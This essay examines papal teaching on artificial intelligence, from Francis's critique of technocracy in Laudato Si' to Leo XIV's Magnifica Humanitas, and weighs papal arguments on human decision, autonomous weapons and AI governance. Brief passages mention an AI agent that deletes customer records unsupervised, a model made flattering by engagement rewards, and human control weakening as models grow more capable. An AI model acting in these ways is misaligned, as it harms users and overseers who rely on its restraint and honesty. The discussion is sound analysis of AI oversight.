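# Popes Francis and Leo XIV on artificial intelligence, human dignity and technocracy

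## Laudato Si' and the critique of technocracy

### Background

Pope Francis, an Argentine, led the Catholic Church from March 2013 until his death in April 2025. Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, succeeded him in May 2025. Both made artificial intelligence (AI) a subject of Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on work, the economy, politics and technology.

Papal texts differ in authority. The Diocese of Gary's *What exactly is an encyclical?* describes an encyclical as a formal teaching letter that is not infallible in itself, though Catholics should strive to assent to it. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks apostolic exhortations below encyclicals and speeches lower still, and InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) also ranks messages lower. Vatican offices also publish texts in their own name, such as *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a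 note on AI and human intelligence. Readers cite most of these documents by paragraph number (n.).

Catholic social teaching took shape in 1891, when Leo XIII addressed industrial labour in *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"). He described workers left "isolated and helpless" before greedy employers (n. 3). He rejected socialism and defended private property (n. 15), but held that a wage must support a frugal worker whatever the contract's terms (n. 45). He also wanted the state to give the poor special protection (n. 37) and workers to form unions (n. 49). In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) calls the tradition a process of shared discernment rather than a handbook of norms (n. 27).

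The critique of technocracy rests on human dignity, the equal worth of every person, which Catholics believe comes from God, who created each person in his image. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that Francis approved, explains why dignity cannot depend on ability. If others granted dignity for a person's gifts, they could also withdraw it (n. 15), and if dignity required the ability to reason, the unborn and people with mental disabilities would be excluded (n. 24).

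### The argument of chapter three

In the third chapter of *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, Francis (2015, nn. 101–136) traces the human causes of environmental damage to what he calls the technocratic paradigm. Under this paradigm, people judge what matters in every part of life by efficiency, control and profit.

Francis begins with gratitude for two centuries of invention, from steam engines to robotics, which he credits with remedying "countless evils" (n. 102). Following John Paul II, he regards science and technology as products of God-given human creativity, and he finds beauty in an aircraft or a skyscraper (n. 103).

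In *Laudato Si'*, Francis writes that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of DNA have given "us" tremendous power, then specifies that they have given it to the people with the knowledge, and especially the money, to use them (n. 104). The distinction matters because a new technology can increase humanity's total power while leaving most people with less control over their own lives. Francis sees no guarantee that this power will be used wisely, because responsibility, values and conscience have not grown at the same pace (n. 105). His examples of its misuse are the atomic bombs of the twentieth century and the technology with which totalitarian regimes killed millions.

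Francis then argues that modern people picture a rational subject who gains control over an external object as if it were formless material (n. 106). Human beings have always altered nature, but for a long time they worked with what things allowed, whereas now they try to extract everything possible. This approach becomes a paradigm when people treat the method and aims of science and technology as the model for all knowledge and run their lives and societies by it (n. 107). Their decisions then leave out whatever the method cannot measure, such as what a forest is worth apart from its timber or what a job means to the person who does it. Specialisation makes this worse because experts who each know a fragment lose sight of the whole (n. 110).

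Much of the language here comes from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and theologian. Francis quotes Guardini's *The End of the Modern World* in nn. 105, 108 and 115. From Guardini he takes the claims that people mistake every increase in power for progress, that modern man has not been trained to use power well, and that the technological mind sees nature as raw material. Guardini also holds that the motive behind technology is ultimately "a lordship over all" rather than profit or human welfare (n. 108). Francis does not quote him in n. 104, where he asks who holds the power, or in n. 109, where he turns to the economy. Guardini described the mentality of an age, and Francis adds attention to owners and the poor, which has older roots in Catholic social teaching.

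Francis's claim that the economy accepts every advance in technology "with a view to profit" (n. 109) does not quite fit the passage he has just quoted from Guardini, which denies that profit is the motive. The two can be reconciled by treating profit as the aim of firms and mastery as the deeper drive of the culture around them, but Francis does not do so himself. In the rest of n. 109 he criticizes markets. He writes that finance overwhelms the real economy, and that some circles trust growth to end hunger and poverty although the market by itself cannot guarantee that everyone shares in development. He says very little about politics, which the paragraph's opening sentence also places under the technocratic paradigm. "Every advance" is also too strong, since firms drop unprofitable inventions and governments forbid some profitable ones.

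The hardest claim in the chapter is that technology is not neutral. In n. 107 Francis argues that technological products create a framework that shapes how people live in ways that suit powerful groups, so a choice that looks purely technical is also a choice about the kind of society people want. This is fairly easy to accept, since a city laid out for cars is hard to live in without one. In n. 108 he goes much further and calls it "inconceivable" nowadays to employ technology as a mere instrument, because its internal logic comes to dominate its users. If that were always true, no reform could succeed, yet in n. 112 he insists that people are free to limit and direct technology, and points to cooperatives of small producers that have adopted less polluting methods. The passages are consistent only if n. 108 describes a strong pressure that people can sometimes resist. Leo XIV later wrote,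 more carefully, that technology is not evil in itself but is never neutral in practice, because the people who design, finance, regulate and use it all shape it (n. 9).

### Workers replaced by machines

The plainest example of the paradigm is a firm that lays off workers and installs machines to cut production costs (n. 128). Francis does not object to the machine itself, which may be an excellent piece of engineering, but installing it shifts power from the workers to the owner. The owner decides by comparing costs, and in that comparison a worker is only an expense. Nobody argued that the other things the job gave the worker were worthless, but a comparison of costs leaves them out. Francis lists them as creativity, planning for the future, the development of talents and relations with others (n. 127).

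Francis objects to cutting jobs to save money because he believes that people have a vocation to work and that work is part of the meaning of life on earth. Financial help for the poor, he argues, must therefore always be a provisional solution. He also makes an economic argument, drawn from earlier teaching, that job losses erode the trust, dependability and respect for rules that any economy relies on, so the short-term saving is "bad business for society".

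Francis's economic argument is a forecast, and he gives no figures for it. An economist could reply that cheaper goods and new trades make up for the lost jobs, as they have in some periods. His argument from vocation does not depend on the forecast and would apply even in a society rich enough to keep everyone in comfort without work, but it rests on a view of work that many people do not share. He also does not discuss in n. 128 jobs so dangerous or deadening that losing them to a machine is a gain. This omission is odd because the chapter opens with gratitude for the hardship that technology has relieved. Francis denies that the increasing replacement of human work should be the *goal* of progress, but he does not ask for a ban on labour-saving machinery. His remedies are public support for small and varied producers and, occasionally, restraints on those with greater resources and financial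 power (n. 129).

In 1891, Leo XIII had in mind an employer who needed labour and could get away with paying too little for it. He condemned the misuse of men "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain" (n. 20), a principle that covers dismissed workers as well as underpaid ones. But most of his practical remedies do not help workers who have been dismissed. A just wage and shorter hours help people who have jobs, and a union has much less leverage once the employer can do without its members.

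### Human beings and the rest of nature

Anthropocentrism is the view that human beings are the centre or measure of the created world. Francis rejects what he calls an excessive form of it and admits that Christians share the blame. Poor teaching about the human being often passed on "a Promethean vision of mastery over the world" (n. 116), when the "dominion" over the earth that the Bible grants humanity properly means responsible stewardship. Domination also extends to people. Those who fail to see the worth of a poor person, a human embryo or a person with disabilities will find it hard to hear the cry of nature (n. 117), and the habit of treating the world as material also leads one person to treat another as a mere object (n. 123).

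Francis rejects equally firmly the opposite view, that a human is one being among others, the product of chance or physical determinism (n. 118). Environmentalists ask people, but not other animals, to look after the planet. He argues that this request makes sense only if humans have unique capacities of knowledge, will and freedom, so refusing to recognise those capacities undermines the duty. For this reason he will not replace a misguided anthropocentrism with "biocentrism", which would put living things in general at the centre.

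The appeal to human abilities in n. 118 shows that only humans can be *responsible* for the earth, but Francis needs more than this. A biocentrist can agree and still deny that humans are worth more than other creatures, and for that higher worth Francis relies on Christian belief (n. 119). The appeal also seems to conflict with the teaching that dignity does not depend on ability. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith offers a way to reconcile the two. It holds that a person has a rational nature even when illness, age or early development prevents its exercise, and that dignity belongs to the person who has that nature (n. 9). On this reading, abilities explain why human beings as a kind have duties towards the earth, but no individual's worth depends on having those abilities.

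### Laudate Deum and artificial intelligence

Eight years later, Francis (2023) returned to the subject in *Laudate Deum*, an apostolic exhortation on the climate crisis timed for the United Nations climate conference in Dubai. He repeats his account of the technocratic paradigm (n. 20) and then extends it to AI. He writes that artificial intelligence and other recent innovations "start with the notion of a human being with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand infinitely, and that in this way the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself" (n. 21). He does not explain how this happens, but presumably a belief in unlimited power leads people to build more powerful technology, whose success then strengthens the belief.

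AI needs lithium and silicon, which are limited, but Francis thinks the greater problem is the ideology, an obsession with increasing human power that reduces everything not human to a mere resource (n. 22). He asks again who will end up with the power (n. 23) and concludes that human beings have turned into "highly dangerous beings", able to threaten their own survival (n. 28).

This treatment of AI is thin, with only one sentence that names it and no system, company or researcher as an example. The sentence fits some of the grander ambitions people have for AI, but it is too broad as a claim about the technology itself, because an engineer can write software to read X-rays without holding any opinion on whether humans have limits. Francis looked at AI much more closely in 2024, in a peace message and an address to the G7.

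In *Laudate Deum*, Francis named the middle position that he had left unnamed in 2015. He writes that Christianity defends the unique and central value of the human being, but that today only a "situated anthropocentrism" is sustainable, one which recognises that human life makes no sense and cannot last without other creatures (n. 67). Some indigenous cultures have reshaped their surroundings for centuries without destroying them, and Francis takes this as evidence that the way out of the paradigm does not lie in denying the human being (n. 27). He borrows the phrase "contact zone" from Donna Haraway (n. 66), a theorist whose work questions sharp boundaries between humans and other animals, but he still gives humans a special status. The following year the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith adopted the term "situated anthropocentrism", and reserved the word "dignity" for human beings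 while affirming that other creatures have a value of their own (n. 28).

### Is the critique anti-modern?

In *The Return of Catholic Anti-Modernism*, published in 2015 in the American religious journal *First Things*, the journal's editor, R. R. Reno, called *Laudato Si'* perhaps the most anti-modern encyclical since the Syllabus of Errors, Pius IX's 1864 list of condemned modern propositions. His best evidence is n. 106, where Francis describes the scientific and experimental method as "already a technique of possession, mastery and transformation". Reno suspects a contradiction, because Francis accepts what scientists using that method have found about the climate. He concedes that Francis credits technology with useful innovations, crucial medicines and a kind of beauty, but finds the overall picture dark. If global warming is a grave threat, he argues, humanity will need all the scientific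 integrity and economic vitality of Western modernity, and denouncing modernity will not help.

Laudato Si' praises science and technology more than Reno allows. Besides expressing gratitude for technology (nn. 102–103), Francis argues that nobody should prevent gifted scientists from using their talents in the service of others, any more than one could stop an artist from creating (n. 131). He also writes that "nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age" (n. 114). His discussion of genetically modified crops is better evidence that he is not an enemy of science, because there he has to judge an actual technology. He declines to make a general judgement (n. 133). He reports that there is no conclusive proof that modified cereals harm people, and that they have brought economic growth in some regions. He worries that land has passed to a few owners and that a few companies may come to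 control the seed (n. 134), which applies the question of who gains power (n. 104) to a particular product. He asks for more independent research (n. 135).

M. Anthony Mills defended Francis on broader grounds. In *Is Pope Francis Anti-Modern?*, published in The New Atlantis, he distinguishes modernity, a period of history, from modernism, a group of ideologies about what that period means. Mills argues that Francis is criticizing one modern philosophy, traceable to Francis Bacon, that treats nature as material for human use. He adds that people exploited nature long before modern science. The Romans stripped forests across the Mediterranean, and loggers reduced the cedar forests of Lebanon to desert. The scientific method therefore cannot be the root of the problem, and Francis can criticize the exploitation of nature without attacking science.

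This is right about the chapter as a whole. In n. 107 Francis criticizes the extension of one method to all of reality, and someone can share that objection and still trust climate physics. It is less convincing about n. 106, where he writes that the method is "in itself" a technique of possession, even before anyone extends it. Mills grants that the rhetoric at times invites the accusation, but the wording of n. 106 actually supports it.

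Reno also complains that Francis gives no natural-law framework for the proper development of technology, and Francis's praise of technology does not answer this. The cooperatives of n. 112 show what good use might look like, and the broad debate Francis wants over modified crops is a sensible procedure. But chapter three contains no test that a legislator or an engineer could use to judge a machine that spares some workers dangerous labour and puts others out of a job.

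## Francis's 2024 peace message and G7 address

### The message for the World Day of Peace

Every year the pope publishes a message for the World Day of Peace, which the Catholic Church observes on 1 January. Pope Francis (2023) devoted the whole 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, to AI, and the Vatican released it on 14 December 2023. Two months earlier, he had written one sentence on the subject in *Laudate Deum*. The 2024 message covers how the software behaves, who gains from it and what governments should do about it.

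Francis denies that research and innovation are "neutral" (n. 2), because people's culture and values shape which problems they work on and what a product is for. He therefore calls AI devices "socio-technical systems". Their effects on people depend on their technical design, the aims of their owners and developers, and the situations in which people use them. For example, when software scores asylum applicants, a use he foresees (n. 5), the agency that orders it decides what counts as a risk, and the applicant has no say. Francis's claim here is weaker than the one in *Laudato Si'*, where he called it "inconceivable" to use technology as a mere instrument. It is also easier to defend, because it leaves people free to design and use AI well. He does not trust developers to do so unprompted, and he asks for bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected.

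In n. 4, Pope Francis discusses two kinds of limit. The first is a limit on knowledge. He says that algorithms offer statistical approximations of the future, not guaranteed predictions, and that something in the world will always escape measurement, however much computing power people have. The second is human mortality. Francis thinks that people who try to overcome every limit through technology, out of an obsessive desire to control everything, risk losing control over themselves, and that the quest for absolute freedom can end in a "technological dictatorship".

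He does not define that phrase, but it most likely means that a few people would rule the rest through AI systems, not that machines would rule. In the same n. 4 he writes that human beings will go on determining or enabling the purpose of what machines do. The dangers he lists nearby all involve people: knowledge and wealth collecting in a few hands, surveillance, systems that rank citizens, and software that steers users by fixing their options (nn. 4–5). Christopher White (2024), who covered the Vatican for the *National Catholic Reporter*, described the passage as a warning about AI without proper regulation. Francis does want regulation, but in n. 4 he blames the refusal to accept limits, which a law cannot easily correct.

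Pope Francis bases his case for human oversight of autonomous weapons, which can find and strike targets without human intervention, on the nature of moral judgement (n. 6). He argues that the human capacity for moral judgement is more than a complex collection of algorithms, so nobody can program it into a machine. Such weapons can therefore "never be morally responsible subjects", and people must keep "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight of them. This conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody should die in war unless someone capable of moral judgement has considered that death. The premise is needed because a landmine is not a moral subject either, so lacking moral responsibility does not by itself set autonomous weapons apart. Francis also does not answer the military argument that a machine without fear or anger might kill fewer civilians than a frightened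 soldier.

In the same paragraph Francis complains that remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. But a human operator still makes the decision when a drone is controlled remotely. If distance has made even that kind of war "cold and detached", then on Francis's own view human control is necessary but not enough.

Finally, Francis urges nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms" (n. 8). States can regulate AI at home, but its scale is global, and international organisations can coordinate agreements and their enforcement. He wants regulation to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wants the poor and others who are seldom heard to have a say in the debate. He does not discuss which systems the treaty should cover first, who would inspect them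 or what would happen to a state that broke it. A peace message need not include draft clauses, but without some of these details it is hard to tell whether he means an arms-control agreement or a general charter of principles.

### What Francis read to the G7

On 14 June 2024, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy, Francis spoke to the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies. White reported that he was the first pope to address the summit. Francis had prepared a long text, *An exciting and fearsome tool* (Pope Francis, 2024), but told the leaders he would read only a shorter version, according to a working transcript from the Vatican (2024). Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) reported that speakers had limited time and that the full text still became part of the official record.

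Some press reports presented passages from the written text as part of the speech. White reports that Francis told the leaders about flint knives and cited software for judges, chatbots and students' essays, but Francis read none of this aloud. Catholic News Service quotes his line about making AI a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm as part of the speech, but it was also only in the written text. Francis also left out a warning that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI. He kept the contrast between choice and decision, the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons and the appeal to politics. The Vatican transcriber notes that he once said "democratic" paradigm when he meant "technocratic".

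### Choice and decision

The address mainly argues that machines can choose but only human beings can decide. Pope Francis writes that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. For example, a program might apply a criterion by refusing every loan above four times the applicant's income, or draw a statistical inference by refusing an applicant because past borrowers with similar records defaulted. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Francis considers a decision more strategic than a choice and says it demands a practical evaluation, which he calls *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He concludes that people must always make the decisions. He warns that making people depend on the choices of machines would condemn humanity to "a future without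 hope", and says that human dignity depends on proper human control over what AI programs choose.

Francis gives the example of software that advises judges on whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, using fixed categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments. It may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objects that such categories can carry prejudice, so that a prisoner's ethnic group, or a parking fine left unpaid years ago, affects the decision. Designers could reduce this problem by leaving out some of the data, although the remaining data may still correlate with what they removed.

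He also objects that human beings develop and can surprise us, which a machine "cannot take into account". Taken literally, this is wrong. A program that puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30 per cent allows for surprise, because that estimate implies that seven in ten such prisoners will not reoffend. Neither the program nor a judge can tell which seven.

A better objection is that the judge may just adopt the score, which in practice gives a machine "the last word" on someone's future, whatever the law provides. A judge who actually decides can hear the prisoner and give weight to remorse that isn't recorded in any category. Pope Francis had already written in the peace message that algorithms must not set aside compassion, mercy and forgiveness, or take away a person's chance to change (n. 5). A judge needs compassion, mercy and forgiveness as well as a forecast, even if the forecast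 is perfect.

Pope Francis's argument is weaker when he turns to generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. He would rather call it "reinforcing" than "generative", because he says it searches large stores of data, repeats the ideas it finds in an appealing form and treats an idea as more valid the more often it appears. He worries that students will think an idea is beyond dispute because they keep seeing it. This worry is reasonable, since a model that learns from text tends to reproduce what is common in it.

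The passage describes the technology incorrectly, though. Unless it is connected to a search tool, a language model does not look up passages and rearrange them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model can then write sentences that nobody has written before. Current systems also solve problems whose answers were not in their training text. Seven months later, *Antiqua et nova* (2025) was more accurate, stating that AI systems can suggest "novel solutions" that their programmers had not anticipated (n. 8).

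### The weapons ban and the appeal to politics

Francis asked for more on weapons at the G7 than in the peace message, where he had asked only for oversight. He now wanted governments to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons, starting with a commitment to greater human control over them. In the English text, he said that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". In the Italian original, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo*, Pope Francis (2024) wrote that no machine should choose *whether* to take a life, which would also rule out a weapon that selects whom to spare. He also asked there for "meaningful" control, which is stronger than "proper" in the translation.

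Governments have moved slowly on even one class of weapon, lethal autonomous weapons, so a treaty on AI "in its many forms" is a long way off. In November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The Holy See, the Church's central government, submitted a position paper on these weapons, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and Leo XIV had by then set out his own rules for them. The states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. Most wanted it to be binding, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, adds that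 diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Francis closed his speech with a defence of politics. He told the leaders that many people find the word distasteful because some politicians are corrupt or inefficient, but that the world cannot work without politics. He said everyone should use AI well, and politics must create the conditions for that. He thought it hard to find a single ranking of values that all cultures share, so he proposed shared principles instead. His model was the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, according to White.

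The Vatican transcript includes some of what Francis added as he spoke. He recommended *Lord of the World*, an early twentieth-century English novel about a future without politics in which everything becomes uniform. When he quoted his earlier line that a new direction need not stop human creativity, he added that it need not stop artificial intelligence either. He did not mention the treaty in either version of the address, although several of the leaders who could have started work on one were in the room. The only prohibition he asked them for was the one on weapons.

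### Is the distinction a fact or a rule?

Francis presents the contrast between choice and decision partly as a fact about machines and partly as a rule for people. He is describing human beings when he says they "are capable of deciding", but he is setting a rule when he says decision-making "must always be left to the human person". The rule would have little point if a machine's choice could never replace a human decision. The description and the rule are consistent if Francis fears that something important will happen to a person without anyone having decided it. On his account, the software for judges decides nothing, yet its score can keep a prisoner in a cell if the judge relies on it alone.

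The description is hard to test. A program can already list the consequences of an action, weigh them against stated values and give reasons, so "practical evaluation" no longer clearly separates human decisions from machine choices. A defender of Francis has to reply that the program is only making a more elaborate kind of choice, and that a decision requires freedom and a conscience. The two Vatican offices likewise write that only a human being is a moral agent who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences (n. 39). Readers who think human deliberation is itself a kind of inference carried out by a brain will not agree, and Francis gives no argument in the address to persuade them.

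The rule does not depend on winning that argument, because someone can hold that a prisoner deserves a judgement from a person who can answer for it, even if a machine would judge just as well. But the rule must specify which decisions it covers. An airbag inflates according to a fixed criterion, and drivers would not want a person to decide instead. Francis says that humans must decide whether to kill and what happens to a prisoner, and the two offices add medical treatment (n. 74), but neither he nor they give a general test for which decisions require a human.

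AI agents make this gap more serious. These programs pursue a goal through many steps, using other software along the way, and now work for long periods without supervision. If every step that matters needed a human decision, people would have to give up much of what they use agents for. But if the original instruction counts as the decision, the rule forbids almost nothing, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has given an instruction too. Pope Francis saw part of the difficulty, writing that AI can make choices independent of the person and that the good use of advanced systems will not be fully under anyone's control. He wrote this only a few lines after demanding human control and did not explain how to reconcile the two.

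The best reply on his behalf is that an AI agent may act alone, but when it causes harm, a person has to explain, make amends and accept blame, because the agent cannot. The Vatican offices argue similarly that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents (n. 44), and that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated (n. 46). They admit that when nobody understands how a system reached its result, it is hard to establish who is responsible, and they ask for accountability at each stage of the process (n. 44).

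This reply establishes that a person must answer for the harm, but not that the person could have prevented it. Suppose a manager starts an AI agent on Friday and finds on Monday that it has deleted a customer's records. The manager's firm may owe the customer money even though nobody there decided anything about the records, much as a dog's owner owes money for a bite. Compensation may be enough for lost records, but Francis wants a person to have considered the case before someone is killed or kept in prison. His distinction is therefore more useful as a limit on what people may delegate than as a prediction of what machines will be unable to do.

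### Antiqua et nova

Francis approved *Antiqua et nova* on 14 January 2025, and the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education published it two weeks later. On artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Antiqua et nova* mostly reports what other people think. It says many researchers hope to build a single system that works "across all cognitive domains" and can perform any task within the scope of human intelligence (n. 9). Some argue that AGI could one day reach superintelligence, surpassing human intellectual capacities, or help people live far longer through biotechnology. Others fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could eclipse the human person, and still others welcome that. The document does not say whether any of this is expected to happen.

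They do object to the philosophies behind some of these hopes. A note to n. 9 describes transhumanists, who expect technology to take human beings past their biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change people until they are no longer truly human. The offices argue that both treat the body as an obstacle when it is part of the person. They return to AGI in n. 104, again as something hypothetical, then warn against idolatry. They say that people who turn to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves risk making a substitute for God and end up worshipping humanity (n. 105). These passages are brief, though some critics have since complained that Leo XIV dropped AGI altogether.

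In the part on warfare, the Vatican offices write that it is "a small step" from machines that can kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, some AI researchers fear an "existential risk", meaning that the technology could act in ways that threaten entire regions or humanity itself (n. 101). The offices want people to take this danger seriously, but they call misuse by people with malicious intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern" (n. 102).

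This is a narrow account of what those researchers fear. Many of them worry less about weapons than about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values or intentions. The offices come close to that problem in n. 45, where they write that human control over models "may effectively diminish" as the models become more capable of independent learning, and ask how to ensure that AI systems work for people and not against them. They do not connect this with the danger in n. 101.

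The offices argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas people call an AI system intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it produces them (nn. 10–11). They take two modes of human understanding from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas: *intellectus*, an inward grasp of truth, and *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning towards it (n. 14). People exercise both as creatures with bodies and relationships, and they can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset (n. 33). An AI system lacks such experience and works on data within a logical and mathematical framework (n. 31). It can perform tasks but does not have the ability to think (n. 12). The offices conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it (n. 35).

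Antiqua et nova is not equally firm about this throughout. In n. 32 it says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which sounds like a remark about present technology. A note to n. 10 rules out any change, because a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional in nature". If that is right, no performance could count as evidence that a machine thinks, and the claim is philosophical, so engineers can neither confirm nor refute it.

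The claim also implies no limit on what machines can do. The Vatican offices accept that AI can already "supersede" human abilities in many fields (n. 9), and a system that does not think in their sense might eventually do so in every field. They would then have to rely on the older teaching, repeated in n. 34, that dignity does not depend on ability. That teaching would also cover people whom machines had outdone at everything.

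## Leo XIV's choice of name and his programme for governing AI

### The name and the parallel with 1891

Leo XIV explained his name to the cardinals on 10 May 2025, two days after his election. He said he felt called to continue on Francis's path (Leo XIV, 2025). He had chosen the name for several reasons, but mainly because Leo XIII had addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution, in *Rerum Novarum*. Communio's *Why Leo?* quotes Leo XIV as saying that the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which he thought posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

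The parallel holds for labour and ownership because in both periods a new technology changed what employers needed from workers, and a small number of owners gained a great deal of power. A year later, Leo XIV (2026) went further in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, describing "a transformation of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences".

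The analogy with the industrial revolution holds less well for judgement. A power loom replaced a weaver's hands, but a mill owner still decided whom to hire and a magistrate still decided whom to jail. AI systems now make or shape such decisions. Leo XIV said in the same speech that he had heard of algorithms that can block access to healthcare, employment and security because their data is tainted by prejudice. An applicant rejected by a program may find nobody who knows the reason, whereas a rejected weaver could at least argue with the man responsible. Leo XIII's remedies, a just wage and a union, do not help that applicant.

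Leo XIII could ask the state to protect factory workers because the factory stood on its territory. A company can now train an AI model in one country and sell its use in a hundred others, most of which have little power over the company. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV accepts that the Church cannot simply repeat Leo XIII's teaching (n. 4).

For the rest of 2025, he spoke about AI mainly to say what it lacks. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir were among the companies represented at a Rome conference on AI and corporate governance that June, according to the American television station KVIA. In *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) told them that AI has an inherently ethical dimension and needs responsible governance. He also warned against confusing access to data with intelligence, and expressed concern about children's intellectual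 and neurological development. He wrote that wisdom has more to do with recognising the true meaning of life than with having data, a line quoted in USCCB's *Pope*, a report on the US bishops' website. The warning about data suits a search engine better than a model that can solve an unsolved problem. A message that Cardinal Pietro Parolin signed on the pope's behalf the following month was more to the point. Vatican City State's *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV to the AI for Good Global* (2025) states that AI cannot replace the human person in moral judgement.

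### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Near the beginning, he contrasts two biblical building projects, the tower of Babel and Nehemiah's Jerusalem (nn. 7–10). In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, families and tradesmen each repair a stretch of Jerusalem's ruined wall. At the launch, Leo said the image of walls invites everyone to do their part and does not justify shutting people out.

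The people of Babel and the families who rebuilt Jerusalem's wall under Nehemiah are both builders, so Leo is asking why people build and who takes part, not whether to do without technology. Babel illustrates the motive well but is a poor picture of concentrated power, because in Genesis all of humanity joins in. Nehemiah's story fits Leo's politics well, because the families rebuilt the wall together but needed someone with public authority to organise the work and restrain the rich. Nehemiah was a governor with a Persian king's permission and timber, and he made the nobles give back the fields they had taken from indebted neighbours.

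### Private control and systems nobody fully designed

Leo's main political complaint in the encyclical is about private control of technology (nn. 5, 95). *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reports that he repeatedly attacks the concentration of power and data in a few private hands, which he considers a danger especially to children and the most vulnerable. He writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and asks for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job.

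Oversight is harder for AI than for most products, and Leo XIV gives part of the reason when he describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than "built" (n. 98). Christopher Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, used nearly the same image at the launch. He said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, but AI models "are grown" and remain in important ways mysterious to the people who train them. Developers choose the data, the structure of the model and the behaviour they reward, and then have to find out how the resulting model behaves. An inspector therefore cannot approve a model from its plans and has to test it, but tests may miss what it does in situations nobody anticipated.

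Leo also writes that design is never neutral (n. 104). Developers still make moral choices when nobody fully designs a model (n. 98), although it is then not obvious whose values the model carries. A developer who rewards a model for keeping users in conversation has made such a choice, even if the resulting flattery surprises everyone in the company. Together, the two paragraphs put a good deal of weight on the decision to release a model, because a company that cannot foresee everything its product will do can still decide whether it knows enough to sell it.

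This helps explain why Leo asks for slower adoption (n. 106). A hospital that waits can learn whether a diagnostic program makes more mistakes with some patients than with others before its doctors come to depend on it. But if the program finds tumours that doctors miss, some patients will die during the delay. Leo's case for waiting is therefore strongest where the harm would be hard to reverse and the benefit is small or doubtful, as with software that ranks job applicants.

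Slower adoption also does not guarantee slower development, because hospitals and schools could take their time while companies kept training more powerful models at full speed. Winfield and colleagues report that Leo appealed to developers as well as political leaders to slow down and reflect. A developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that by the autumn Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced models and said that competitive pressure should not excuse recklessness.

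### Whose values?

Leo XIV asks who chose the values an AI system follows, while engineers who work on alignment mostly ask whether they can make it follow a given set of values or intentions. He writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ..." (n. 107). If a company solved the engineering problem completely, a billion people might ask its model about euthanasia, debt or when a soldier may disobey an order. A few employees would have decided how the model answers, and most users could neither question those employees nor vote them out.

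The sentence makes most sense as a claim about power. On this reading, people who set the values of a system that everyone uses should have to defend their choices to outsiders, and someone outside the company should be able to overrule them. Leo can hardly mean that the public should decide what is right, because Catholic teaching holds that some acts are wrong however many people approve of them, and a wide consultation could easily produce a model whose answers on abortion he would reject. This reading leaves open who should be able to overrule the company. A government with that power could also make the model repeat its propaganda, so Leo needs the oversight to be independent of governments as well as of companies.

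He also assumes that the few can get their morality into the model. His own description of AI systems as cultivated more than built is a reason to doubt this. Even if an assembly representing all of humanity agreed on a list of values, the model might still not follow them when it mattered. That is an engineering problem, which giving more people a say does not solve. Solving it would still not make the choice of values legitimate.

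### Disarming AI

Leo's best-known phrase is his call in n. 110 for AI to be "disarmed", by which he means freed from military, commercial and geopolitical races for dominance. At the launch he said that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He wanted AI freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He argued that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control.

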